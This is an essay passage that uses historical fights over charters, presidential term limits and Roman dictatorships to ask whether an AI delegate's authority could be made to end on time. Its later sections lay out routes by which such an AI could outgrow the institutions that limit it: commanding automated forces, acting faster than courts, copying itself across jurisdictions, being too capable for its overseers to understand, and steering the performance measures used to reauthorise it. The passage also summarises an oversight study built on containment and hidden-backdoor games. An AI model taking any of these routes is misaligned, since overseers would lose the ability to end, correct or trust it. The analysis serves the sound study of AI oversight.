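A charter without an end date can still be challenged in court, on the grounds that its holder has abused its powers or never had them. The standard English proceeding was *quo warranto*, Latin for "by what warrant", in which the Crown challenges someone to prove his right to the powers he exercises. Edward I used it against his landowners. An order printed in *Edward I*, a collection of his statutes, required people who claimed franchises, such as a private right to hold a court, to come and show their warrant. If they stayed away,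 the local sheriff, on whom the procedure depended, would seize the franchises for the king until they appeared.

In 1629, Charles I chartered the Massachusetts Bay Company, which looked like an ordinary trading company. The charter did not require the company to meet in any particular place. When its leading members emigrated in 1630, they turned the company's government into the colony's government. They also took the charter with them, so the king could no longer have it collected in London.

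In 1634 the king's advisers, the Privy Council, wrote to demand the charter back. The colonists replied that only their General Court could decide, and that it would not meet until September. Meanwhile they began to fortify an island in Boston harbour. John Winthrop, who had led the emigration, recorded in his journal that in January 1635 the colony's ministers advised the colonists to defend themselves if the king sent a governor and they were able to resist, and otherwise to "avoid or protract".

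The attorney general began *quo warranto* proceedings against the company that June. Several members still in England appeared in court and gave up their claims. The judges eventually ruled against the company's former governor in London, Matthew Cradock, and ordered the seizure of its privileges. But the people governing Massachusetts never appeared, no English sheriff could serve papers on them, and the charter was in Boston. Charles chose Sir Ferdinando Gorges to govern New England. The ship built to take him there broke at its launch, and Gorges could not afford to mount an expedition himself. In 1638 the Privy Council demanded the charter again, and the colonists sent a humble petition instead. By then Charles was facing a rebellion in Scotland, and a civil war in England followed.

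Massachusetts was so small that a modest royal fleet could probably have taken Boston at any time in the 1630s, and the ministers' advice shows that the colonists knew it. The company was far weaker than the Crown overall, but the Crown couldn't afford to send enough of its forces to Massachusetts, and then it was busy elsewhere. By delaying, the colonists held on for another half-century.

Charles II's government tried again in 1683 with another *quo warranto*, and an official named Edward Randolph carried the writ to Boston. It failed as before because English sheriffs had no authority there, and it also arrived too late for anyone to answer it in time. The Crown's lawyers then moved to Chancery and used *scire facias*, which asks a court to cancel a royal grant. This proceeding did not require anyone to find the defendants. If the sheriff of Middlesex reported twice that he could not find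 the company in his county, the court could treat it as notified and rule in its absence. Chancery annulled the charter in October 1684.

The lawyers had switched from forfeiture to nullity, so they no longer needed to seize anything in Massachusetts, only to have a court declare the grant void. The old government still carried on much as before for a year and a half. In 1686 the king's new appointees took over, and a royal governor, Sir Edmund Andros, followed in December with a small force of soldiers.

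The colonists submitted to a ruling that they could have ignored in 1637 because they now had more to lose. Boston's merchants depended on trade with England and its other colonies, and a war with neighbouring Native peoples in 1675 and 1676 had left heavy debts. The colony's senior magistrates had voted to submit in 1683, although the elected deputies refused. Landowners also worried about their titles, which came from the company and which Andros told them were worthless without the charter.

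The colonists revolted in April 1689, when they heard that William of Orange had invaded England. They jailed Andros and revived their old government as a stopgap, but their agents in London asked the new king to restore the charter. In 1691 he gave them a different one, under which the Crown appointed the governor. They accepted it, and the company never returned.

### The East India Company

The East India Company was by far the strongest of these holders. Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia for fifteen years. In 1609 James I replaced this with a charter that had no end date, but the Crown could cancel it on three years' notice. Parliament later returned to fixed terms and made the company pay for extensions. In 1744, for example, the company lent the government £1 million at low interest in return for an extension of its privileges to 1780.

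By the second half of the eighteenth century, the East India Company was also a government. It won a decisive battle in Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there. It used the taxes to hire soldiers, who took more territory. By 1857 its forces included roughly 230,000 Indian soldiers, more than the whole regular British army.

The East India Company could also fight in Parliament, where many members owned its stock. In 1783 Charles James Fox introduced a bill to put commissioners chosen by Parliament in charge of the company, which campaigned hard against it. The bill passed the Commons, but George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed Fox's government. Yet the next prime minister, William Pitt, got his own India Act through Parliament within a year, and it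 gave ministers much of the control that Fox had wanted.

The East India Company survived every renewal date in its charters. Parliament used the dates to bargain, and from 1793 onward it usually took something away from the company when it granted another twenty years. In 1813 the company lost its monopoly of trade with India. In 1833 it lost the China trade and had to stop trading altogether, which left it purely a government, holding its territories in trust for the Crown. The Act of 1853 dropped the fixed term and let the company rule until Parliament decided otherwise.

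Parliament decided otherwise five years later. In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the company's Bengal army mutinied, and a large part of northern India joined them. Britain sent tens of thousands of its own troops to suppress the rebellion, and ministers then announced that they would abolish the company's rule. The company had commanded the largest army in the British Empire, but its directors responded with a petition, written by their employee, the philosopher John Stuart Mill. He pointed out that the company had won an empire in India at about the time the government was losing one in America. He also argued that ministers had long had the final say over Indian policy and so shared the blame for whatever had gone wrong. Parliament passed the Government of India Act in August 1858, and the Crown took over that autumn.

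The East India Company did not resist partly because the people who controlled it lived in Britain, while its soldiers were in India. The directors met in London. The Act of 1853 had cut their number from twenty-four to eighteen and let the Crown appoint some of them, and the shareholders who elected the rest lived mostly in Britain. Their houses, savings and families were within reach of British courts, and a director who ordered the army to resist would have been committing treason. The shareholders also had a financial reason to accept the change. Since 1833 they had been entitled to a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year out of Indian taxes, and the Act of 1858 left it in place. The company survived until 1874 as little more than an office for paying it. Resisting would have meant risking that guaranteed income in a civil war.

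The company also kept needing money and troops from the state. In 1772, close to bankruptcy after a famine in Bengal and a credit crisis in London, it asked the government for help. The government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which made the company's directors show ministers their correspondence from India about revenue, war and diplomacy. The Royal Navy protected the sea route, and regiments of the British army served alongside the company's own. In 1857 the Bengal army, the largest of the company's three, rebelled, so the company needed British troops more than ever just when ministers were deciding its future.

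Mill was partly right about who was in charge. Pitt's Act had set up a Board of Control in 1784, whose members could read and rewrite the directors' dispatches to India. On matters of war and diplomacy, the Board could send orders through a secret committee of directors without telling the rest. By 1858, British officials had been carrying out instructions approved by ministers for more than seventy years. That year Lord Canning, the governor-general in Calcutta, kept his post and became the Crown's viceroy. Parliament might have found it much harder to take over in one step in 1780, before these controls existed.

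The strongest objection to this account is that London was months away for most of the period, and a governor-general or a group of officers could have ignored everyone there, as the colonists of Massachusetts had. Company officers had defied their superiors over pay and privileges more than once. But these men were British and expected to go home to British pensions. They were also a small minority, dependent on Indian soldiers and taxpayers who had no particular reason to help them set up an independent state. The nearest thing to armed resistance came in 1859, when the company's European soldiers protested at being transferred to the Crown without a new enlistment bounty. About 10,000 of them took a discharge and went home, and they made no attempt to save the company.

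The size of the company's army is therefore a poor measure of how well the company could resist Parliament. The army could defeat Indian princes, but its members wanted different things, and hardly any wanted to fight Britain for the company's shareholders. An AI delegate might have no shareholders to buy out and no officers waiting for a pension, so its apparent strength would be a better measure of how well it could resist.

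The table compares what each holder could resist with and what it still needed from the enforcer. Massachusetts appears twice because its needs changed.

| Holder | Means of resistance | What it still needed from its enforcer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious houses acquiring land, 1279 to 1391 | Sympathetic lords, uses | Licences, and royal courts that would protect its title | Growth slowed, but existing land stayed with the Church |
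| English monasteries, 1536 to 1540 | Armed tenants and gentry in the North | Legal title and pensions; its defenders needed a royal pardon | The Crown took everything |
| Second Bank of the United States, 1832 to 1836 | Control of credit, friends in Congress | A renewal vote and federal deposits | Federal charter lapsed; the bank lasted five more years under Pennsylvania law |
| Massachusetts Bay Company, 1635 | Distance and delay | Very little in the short term | The company kept its charter |
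| Massachusetts Bay Company, 1684 | Distance and delay | Access to English trade, secure land titles | Chancery annulled the charter, and royal officials took over in 1686 |
| East India Company, 1858 | A very large army, influence in Parliament | Loans, British troops, and dividends for its shareholders | The Crown took over its powers and its army |

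## Can a time limit hold when no one is stronger than the person it binds?

From 1938 until 2000 Mexico had eleven presidents, all from the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) or its direct predecessor. The constitution allowed each of them one six-year term, and all eleven left on time, though no opposition party was strong enough to force them out. A president in those years commanded the army, ran the party and usually picked his own successor.

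Cases like this are the main objection to the claim that a limit needs a stronger enforcer. Bacon could overrule Burdett's trustees, and Parliament could reach the East India Company's directors at home, but it is hard to name anyone who could have overpowered a sitting Mexican president. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, draw on earlier political science to explain why the limit held. Because no president could stay, ambitious politicians could hope for high office if they remained loyal to the party. A president who refused to leave would have ended that hope for the people he needed to run the country.

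A time limit can hold without a stronger party to enforce it if it is *self-enforcing*, meaning that everyone involved, including the person it binds, does better by keeping it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the policing of rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. Citizens can restrain an official only by acting together, so a limit on government lasts only if the official expects them to do so and therefore finds it in his interest to obey.

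### Two groups and a ruler

Suppose a country consists of farmers and townspeople, and its ruler's term ends on 31 December. If he stays on, each group loses 3, perhaps in higher taxes. A group that resists loses 1 whether or not it succeeds, because people miss work and risk arrest. The ruler's army can put down either group alone, but he cannot govern if both refuse to pay taxes and obey him, so resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. The table gives each group's total loss once the ruler tries to stay.

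| | Townspeople resist | Townspeople stay home |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers resist | Farmers lose 1, townspeople lose 1 | Farmers lose 4, townspeople lose 3 |
| Farmers stay home | Farmers lose 3, townspeople lose 4 | Farmers lose 3, townspeople lose 3 |

If the townspeople resist, the farmers lose 1 by joining them and 3 by staying home, so they join. If the townspeople stay home, the farmers lose 4 by resisting and 3 by staying home, so they stay home too. The townspeople are in the same position. Two outcomes are therefore stable, meaning that neither group can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Either both groups resist or neither does. Both groups would be better off if both resisted, but they can get stuck staying home even if everyone in the country wants the ruler gone.

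Each group has to guess what the other will do. If the farmers think the townspeople will resist with probability *p*, their expected loss from resisting is 1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. If they stay home, they lose 3. They should resist if *p* is more than one-third. In general, the threshold is the harm from resisting (here 1) divided by the loss from an overstay (here 3). A ruler who doubles the harm from resisting, by arresting more people, raises the threshold to two-thirds. If he can raise the harm above 3, neither group will resist, whatever it expects of the other.

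The ruler makes a similar calculation. If he expects both groups to resist, he does better to leave on 31 December than to try to stay and have them throw him out. When he leaves, nobody has to resist and nobody loses anything. His expectation of resistance has enforced the limit, though an outsider might not see that.

He could also buy off one of the groups without paying the other. If he pays the townspeople 2.5, they lose only 0.5 from an overstay, which is less than the cost of resisting, so they won't resist even if they are sure the farmers will. Weingast also stresses that differences in citizens' positions make the problem hard to solve without central direction.

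Suppose the law required the ruler to leave "when the emergency is over" instead of on a fixed date. The farmers might think it ended in June and the townspeople in December, and whichever group moved first would lose 4. With a fixed date, both groups know when the term ends, and each knows that the other knows. The economist Thomas Schelling called an outcome like this a *focal point*, one that people settle on because each expects the others to. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, ranks Schelling's idea among the most important in social theory and argues that political institutions rest on it. A date can raise each group's estimate that the other will act, perhaps from one in five to one in two. In this example that is enough, even though the ruler is no weaker and a group that acted alone would still lose 4.

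Versteeg and colleagues note that China's government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it. But when Xi Jinping wanted to remain president for more than ten years, the Communist Party had the term limit removed from the text in 2018. A breach of a term limit is harder to dispute than a breach of free speech, because anyone can count the years.

People still need to agree on what counts as a violation. Hadfield and Weingast (2011) built a model in which people deter wrongdoing without a central enforcer. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) explain that ordinary people punish offenders, for example by refusing to cooperate with them. To do this, people need a shared standard of what deserves punishment and an institution that can state it clearly and publicly, but the institution needs no force of its own. On this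 view, a court without police could still help end a ruler's term by announcing that it was over.

### Rome's six-month dictators

For about three centuries, the Romans appointed dictators for particular jobs. Most commanded an army in a crisis, but others only held an election or hammered a ritual nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple. A dictator outranked the consuls, the two magistrates who normally led the state, and had to resign when the job was done, or after six months at the latest. The evidence for the early centuries is late and partly legendary, so we can't verify every resignation. But Roman writers remembered no dictator before Sulla who used the office to become a permanent ruler.

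One dictator did try to exceed his mandate. In 363 BC, as the Romans told the story, Lucius Manlius took office to hammer in the nail but began conscripting men for a war. All the tribunes, officials whom the common people elected to protect them, opposed him, and he resigned. One of them prosecuted him the following year.

An ordinary dictator had good reasons to leave. His soldiers were citizens, and many had farms to get back to. The other senators wanted commands of their own, and some dictators faced prosecution once they were private citizens again. To stay past his six-month term, he would have needed all these people to keep obeying him, and they knew when the term ended. Rost explains Cincinnatus's resignation in much the same way.

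After the war against Hannibal ended in 201 BC, the Romans appointed no dictators for more than a century. In that time their wars moved overseas and lasted longer. More soldiers had little land, and they looked to their general for plunder and for a farm when they left the army. Historians disagree about how sudden this change was, but it mattered in 88 BC, when a popular assembly took a lucrative eastern command from Lucius Cornelius Sulla and gave it to his rival Marius. Sulla led his army against Rome. All but one of his senior officers deserted him, but the soldiers followed, apparently because they expected Marius to take other men to the war and leave them without plunder. As in the example, only one of the two groups resisted, and it failed.

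Sulla fought his way back to power in 82 BC, and a new law made him dictator with no end date. He had hundreds of his enemies killed and rewrote much of the constitution. Then he resigned within about three years, though nobody could have forced him to. Julius Caesar reportedly thought this showed political ignorance. Sulla's resignation counts against any theory that rulers leave only under pressure, but it isn't evidence that the six-month limit on dictators worked, because he had ignored it.

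Caesar's civil war began with a dispute between him and his opponents in the Senate about when his command in Gaul was due to end. Historians still argue about who was right. When the Senate ordered him to give up his army in January 49 BC, he invaded Italy with soldiers who had followed him for years. He was dictator for eleven days that year, then again for about a year. In 46 BC he was made dictator for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. Within weeks, a group of senators ended his rule by stabbing him to death. But more civil wars followed, and the eventual winner, Augustus, ruled until his death without calling himself dictator.

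The six-month limit on dictators was as clear in 82 BC as it had been in 300 BC. A clear date had helped soldiers and senators refuse a dictator, but only when they were already willing to.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

There are many more cases among modern presidents, and they are better documented. Versteeg and colleagues surveyed countries whose constitutions limited presidential terms at any point after 2000, leaving out some very small or unusual ones. They found 234 cases, in 106 countries, of a president's final permitted term running out between 2000 and August 2018. They counted a president twice if he extended his time in office and then reached the new limit.

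They counted any formal step, such as starting to amend the constitution or going to court, as an attempt to stay. They counted an informal proposal only if the president took concrete steps and there was real conflict over it, such as mass protests or the intimidation of opponents. Zambia's Frederick Chiluba counts as having tried and failed because his government drafted an amendment and dropped it the day before it was due in parliament. Brazil's Lula da Silva does not count as having tried, because he turned down his supporters' proposal for a third term.

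There were 60 attempts at evasion among the 234 cases, or 26 per cent, although Versteeg and colleagues write "about one-third". They put the share at about half when they exclude the world's strongest democracies. Forty attempts succeeded, which is two-thirds of the attempts and about one in six of all the cases.

None of the presidents openly ignored the constitution. An earlier survey, which Versteeg and colleagues cite, had found nine leaders who did so between 1870 and 1993. The recent presidents looked for a way to stay that was at least arguably legal. In five cases they replaced the constitution and claimed that this restarted the count of terms, and in three they postponed elections. Both methods worked every time. Five of the six who relied mainly on courts to reinterpret the limit succeeded, as did 25 of the 40 who tried to amend it.

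Installing a placeholder was the least successful method and worked in only two of six cases. Vladimir Putin managed it with Dmitry Medvedev from 2008 to 2012. But once a placeholder has the president's powers, his patron may be unable to hold him to the deal. This happened in Mexico before the long run of PRI presidents who left office on time. Plutarco Elías Calles dominated three presidents after his own term ended in 1928, but the fourth, Lázaro Cárdenas, exiled him to the United States.

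This pattern fits the coordination account fairly well. If a president stayed past a known date, everyone would have the same reason to refuse him on the same day. A new constitution or a helpful court ruling makes it less clear that he is breaking a rule, so the farmers can no longer be sure that the townspeople will agree with them. An amendment is riskier for him because it usually needs a public vote in parliament or a referendum, and opponents can organise around that vote.

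Of the 15 amendment attempts that failed, 12 met popular resistance. In Malawi in 2002, President Bakili Muluzi used bribes and a party militia to win support for abolishing the presidential term limit, and came within three votes of the two-thirds majority he needed. He then asked for just one extra term, but this smaller request did much worse. Opposition parties that had backed the first proposal refused to back the second, and business owners joined the churches, students and foreign donors who already opposed him. Perhaps the close vote had shown each group how many others were ready to refuse.

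Presidents in authoritarian countries are especially likely to misjudge this. People may claim to support a regime because they feel pressured to, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. The president hears that he is popular, and each opponent thinks he is nearly alone. A small protest can then grow very quickly as people find out what others really think.

Something like this happened in Burkina Faso in 2014. Blaise Compaoré had ruled for twenty-seven years and appeared to have the votes in parliament to extend his time in office again. Some prominent allies had already left to form an opposition party. Tens of thousands of people protested, and some set the parliament building on fire. The army then forced Compaoré to resign.

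That last step could support the opposite view, since the army was stronger than Compaoré once it turned on him. But he had been its commander. A president's military strength consists largely of soldiers who obey him, so the army's power to remove him is hard to separate from his dependence on it. In Paraguay, by contrast, President Horacio Cartes gave up seeking re-election in 2017 without a coup, after protesters burned part of the Congress building. He announced his decision in a letter to the Archbishop of Asunción.

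Courts did much less to enforce presidential term limits than English judges did to enforce limits on dead landowners. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that stopped an attempt at evasion, Colombia's Constitutional Court, which in 2010 blocked a referendum that would have let Álvaro Uribe run for a third term. Uribe stepped down, even though some reports put his approval rating at 90 per cent. Niger's constitutional court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja in 2009, but he dissolved the court and held his referendum anyway. Soldiers overthrew him the following February. In 30 per cent of the successful evasions, courts helped the president.

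The study cannot establish how many presidents left because of the limit. Some may have wanted to retire, or believed in handing over power, as George Washington did after two terms when the US Constitution set no limit. Versteeg and colleagues acknowledge this and don't try to estimate the limit's effect. The attempts to stay are also a biased sample, because a president who expects mass resistance will probably not try. The cases where a limit works best may therefore be among the 174 in which the president made no attempt. For the same reason, the two-thirds success rate comes mostly from presidents who thought they could win.

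The design of the limit may also matter. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to leave office if they can run again later, because they lose less by leaving. Their rivals also have time to grow stronger in the meantime. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) uses a new dataset to compare countries where the two chambers of parliament vote jointly on amendments with countries where they vote separately. When each chamber must approve an amendment, either can block a change the president wants.

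Events since 2018 include examples of both kinds. Xi began his third term as president in 2023. Evo Morales had persuaded Bolivia's constitutional court to remove the term limit, but the ruling didn't make the police willing to defend him. He resigned in November 2019 after a disputed election, weeks of protests and a police mutiny, when the head of the army suggested that he go. Courts were more useful in Senegal, where the Constitutional Council annulled President Macky Sall's postponement of the February 2024 election amid large protests, and he left office on schedule in April.

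### What the holder has to need

The objection is right that a limit doesn't need a single outside enforcer who could beat the holder in a fight. The first premise of the argument about AI delegates is too narrow if "enforcer" means only a court or a government. Thousands of people can enforce a limit together, even if the ruler could defeat any one of them and none of them has official authority over him. Sometimes he complies before they do anything, because he expects them to refuse.

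But the holders in these cases still depended on other people. Mexican presidents needed their party, early Roman dictators needed farmers to keep serving as soldiers, and Compaoré needed his army. The second premise mostly stands, since it already allowed for holders who were strong but dependent, but these cases show that the dependence can be spread across many people. A limit can hold without a stronger enforcer if the holder needs many people who can refuse, and if they expect enough others to refuse too.

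The same condition would have to hold for an AI delegate. After its end date, the AI would still have to need work or consent from many people, and be unable to replace those who stopped providing it. Those people would have to be able to bear the consequences of stopping. They would also need a way, independent of the AI, to learn that the date had passed and to judge what the others would do. Otherwise the AI could persuade the farmers that the townspeople had already given in.

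Rost's point that a formal override is not enough if nobody can use it applies here. Anyone can stop work, but people might be unable to organise a mass refusal against a far more capable system. Rost also warns that normally independent checks can fail together if they all rely on the same ability to see what the AI is doing. If so, having many groups that could each refuse would offer less protection than their number suggests.

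All of this assumes that the AI would need human cooperation, which is a separate question. If it didn't, people could still refuse to help, but that would not slow it down, just as Sulla's officers did not slow him down by walking out.

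## How could an AI delegate become more powerful than the institutions that limit it?

An AI delegate that only carried out a dead person's wishes would need almost as much human cooperation as the dead person does. Estate lawyers have begun to discuss appointing one. In *Legacy Planning Once Removed Ep48*, a podcast from the law firm McGuireWoods, they describe a trustee trained on someone's emails, texts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions to decide as that person would have. They mention Beryl Buck, who left a fortune to the needy of one Californian county. It grew so much after her death that the people in charge of it wanted to spend some of it in neighbouring counties. A judge had to work out what she had meant, and in 1986 he refused to allow the change.

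In *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, Catanzaro (2024) warns that using AI to carry out dead people's wishes would give them unprecedented control over property and heirs. A will's words are fixed, so they usually fit the world less well as time passes, but a language model could keep applying a dead person's intentions to new situations. Catanzaro argues that the reformers who weakened the rule against perpetuities didn't anticipate this, and he wants lawmakers to reconsider those reforms. He fears that the result will be land nobody can sell and extreme concentrations of wealth, both controlled by "indifferent machines".

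Hirsch thought that people put up with perpetual trusts because judges can revise them. Judges mostly step in when circumstances have changed and the document gives no sensible answer, but an AI trustee would always have an answer. If a judge accepted the AI's account of what Buck would have wanted, Buck would in effect be revising her own trust after her death.

But an AI trustee would have no power over a judge who rejected its account. Suppose the farmer from the earlier example dies in 2030, leaving his farm under the direction of such a program. Software can't own land, so a trust company has to hold the title and follow the program's decisions. If a judge rules the trust void, the company transfers the farm to Ben, just as human trustees would. The program can keep issuing instructions, but they have no legal force, which makes them a nullity in Hart's sense.

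This assumes that somebody like Ben sues. *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford, 2026) argues that the real purpose of the old rule requiring every trust to have identifiable beneficiaries was to make sure someone with a legal claim was watching the trustee. The law now allows trusts for pets and frozen human remains, and Crawford thinks it most likely allows trusts that maintain an AI companion forever. A companion can't sue its trustee. Relatives who would get the money if the trust failed might sue, but only if they know about the trust.

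### A company with nobody in it

A judge also needs someone to give orders to. Building on a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern, LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, considers what happens if there is nobody. A person sets up a limited liability company, binds it to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws, leaving it with no human members. The program can then use the company's rights to own property, sign contracts, hire lawyers and spend money on political campaigns. It can also form more companies and put other programs in control of them.

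LoPucki expects these entities to do best in crime, because a program can't be imprisoned. He blames four features of company law: a program can legally have sole control of most kinds of company, companies can easily move to another legal system, governments often can't tell who controls the companies they charter, and states compete to sell charters, which discourages them from tightening the rules. Some lawyers doubt that the statutes allow a company with nobody in it, and Bayern answers them in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019).

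Even if Bayern is right, a court can still act against the company. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. A newborn, for example, can own a house but can't sell it. In LoPucki's arrangement, the company owns the house and the program sells it. If a court dissolves the company, the program can no longer legally own anything, and banks and land registries will stop dealing with it.

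How much that matters depends on what the program has. Its land can't be moved, and a bank will freeze its account on a judge's order. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, because whoever holds the digital key can spend it without a bank. A court can reach the people whose servers host the program if it can identify them and they live in its jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic recently reported unauthorised actions by AI systems, which Fourie notes nobody has yet attributed to any particular company or developer.

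So courts can mostly reach an AI trustee and can partly reach an algorithmic entity. Veitch (2025), a legal theorist, goes much further and argues that AI's harms increasingly exceed what any legal or political institution can restrain. Such a general claim is hard to assess without asking where enforcement would fail. An enforcer has to notice that a delegate is still operating after its term has ended, want to stop it, act in time, find the resources it is using, and be strong enough to take them away. A delegate can escape enforcement by defeating any one of these steps.

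### Force

The most obvious way for an AI delegate to become more powerful than the institutions that limit it is to control the weapons. Governments currently need people to do their policing and fighting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that this restrains a government, because its soldiers and police can refuse orders, and it can't treat the groups they come from too badly. Compaoré lost power when his army turned on him. That passage is about governments that automate their security forces, but a delegate in command of automated forces would have the same advantage. Its forces couldn't desert, and it might be able to stop protests before they grew.

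In this case, the enforcer knows the date has passed and wants to act, but can't take back the delegate's power. To prevent this, a state could keep people in its armed forces who can refuse orders, and never give a delegate command of the forces that would have to remove it. Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to discourage this, since a country that insists on human soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't.

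### Speed

A program can move money in seconds, while even an urgent court order usually takes hours or days, so an account may be empty before officials can seize it.

Acting quickly helps an AI delegate less against an end date than against a sudden revocation, because everyone knows the date in advance. A bank can agree years ahead to freeze an account on 31 December. The Grok bots gained nothing by acting quickly, because their requests had no effect without a user's approval. A judge can also cancel a transfer after it has happened, if the recipient is within the court's reach and isn't an innocent buyer whom the law protects.

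Enforcement therefore keeps working if actions are blocked by default until approved. But waiting for approval is expensive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that keep strict human oversight will lose business to those that give AI more control, and that financial markets may become too fast for people to take part in. A firm whose trading program has to wait three minutes for permission will soon ask for an exemption.

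### Copying across jurisdictions

A delegate could also run in several countries at once. If a court in one of them shuts it down, copies elsewhere keep running, and the court may not know how many there are. LoPucki adds that the company around the program can also move by obtaining a charter from a more welcoming government. The Second Bank of the United States did this in 1836 when it became a Pennsylvania bank. That bank had a famous president and a large building in Philadelphia, whereas an algorithmic entity could be anonymous. LoPucki reports that most American states will charter a company without learning who is behind it. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to report who controls them, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

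Here the enforcer cannot find the delegate. Governments could partly fix this by checking who controls a company before they charter it and by agreeing not to recognize a delegate whose authority has ended elsewhere. A single government that refused to join could undermine the agreement, which is roughly what LoPucki expects.

However, a copy of the program doesn't have the original's authority. If the farmer's AI trustee copies itself to a server abroad, Ben still owns the farm. Likewise, Biddle didn't regain the federal deposits when his bank got a Pennsylvania charter. Copying protects a delegate that can earn its own income or has already moved its assets. It does much less for one whose power consists of a government's permission to approve loans or set interest rates.

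### Superior understanding

An enforcer might have plenty of force and time, and know where the delegate is, but be unable to tell what it is doing. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed *cognitive comparability*, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those who are governed. The philosopher John Rawls thought political power must rest on reasons that citizens can follow. Philip Pettit thought people are free only if they can effectively contest what those in power do. Joseph Raz asked for less. He thought an authority can be legitimate even if nobody understands its reasoning, as long as it helps people do what they already have reason to do, but they must still be able to judge its record.

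Rost distinguishes between systems that are *opaque* and systems that are *incomprehensible*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. COMPAS was opaque because its maker kept its workings secret, but it was a simple statistical model, and publishing it would have solved that problem. A far more capable system might be incomprehensible, meaning that people couldn't follow its reasoning even with full access to it. If such systems turn out to be only opaque, better research tools may eventually help people understand them, and Rost accepts that this would change his assessment substantially.

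Rost tests the idea on an imaginary institution he calls a bounded superintelligent authority. It is much more capable than any human institution at most of the work of governing, but a constitution confines it to a defined task, such as checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and its authority ends unless they periodically reauthorise it. Rost also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. He thinks it fails even though it is close to an ideal AI delegate with an end date.

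An AI delegate could become more powerful partly because its task would keep growing. Legislatures would see how well it performed and give it more to do. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards because the intervention had worked. The boundaries of its task would also be vague, and it would be better than anyone at finding reasons why a related problem fell within them.

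Reauthorisation is meant to catch this, but the votes could take place on schedule every time without being much of a check. Reviewers would have to judge the system by some measure of its performance, and the system could anticipate and influence that measure. It might even be the only one able to tell whether the measure still reflected what people cared about.

I think this shows less about end dates than it seems to, because a legislature can let a system's authority lapse without understanding the system. If the members can't tell whether it has done well, they can decline to renew it for that reason alone. Understanding becomes essential later, when someone has to check that the system has really stopped.

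Rost also answers the charge that his argument is circular. His tests come from democratic theory, which requires that people can understand and contest their rulers, so a system defined as beyond human understanding seems bound to fail. He replies that the tests gave varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely pass on accountability, while COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy. He adds that each failure should make us ask whether the fault lies with the imagined institution or the theory, and that exposing the theory's hidden assumption is itself a result.

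The second reply is better than the first. Varied results for central banks and sentencing software don't show that the verdict on a superintelligence could have been different. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so it's not surprising that the checks fail at that point. He explains what would go wrong beyond it, but we can't infer from his argument how far away it is.

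In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure something like the gap in power between an AI delegate and the institutions that limit it. They had language models play four games in which one model oversees and another tries to get past it. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games in eleven. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

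| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. All four figures are also optimistic, because they are for an overseer who can work through the best possible chain of intermediate AI systems. Success falls further as the gap widens. But these were simple games, and the models, all from 2025 or earlier, deceived only because they were instructed to. The percentages come from fitted curves and don't estimate the odds of a court stopping a real delegate.

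The paper also gives a formula for how such risks add up. If each round of oversight fails with probability *p*, and a single failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a delegate comes up for renewal every five years and oversight has a 10 per cent chance of failing each time. The chance of still having control drops below half at the seventh renewal, after 35 years. With a 1 per cent chance of failure, that takes 69 renewals, or 345 years.

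Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge the results without following its reasoning. For example, a legislature can check whether an AI that runs a power grid kept the power on, but it would struggle to check whether an AI that ran its foreign policy had prevented a war.

### Dependence

In the remaining route, the enforcer can still end the delegate's authority but no longer has much reason to, so the delegate doesn't need to resist anyone.

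Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that governments look after people partly because people vote, but more because states need their citizens. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to defend it, officials to run it, and a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced to. Even a dictator needs people to staff his secret police. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

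Now suppose that AI systems gradually take over most of this work. The government collects its taxes from the profits of AI companies, so it loses little if its citizens are badly educated or out of work. AI systems also do much of the policing and administration, so officials can't obstruct a policy by refusing to carry it out. Citizens may still vote, but each year the government can ignore them with fewer consequences. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies adopt AI when their competitors do, and governments adopt it because it is cheaper and because rival countries have it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to *rentier states*, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

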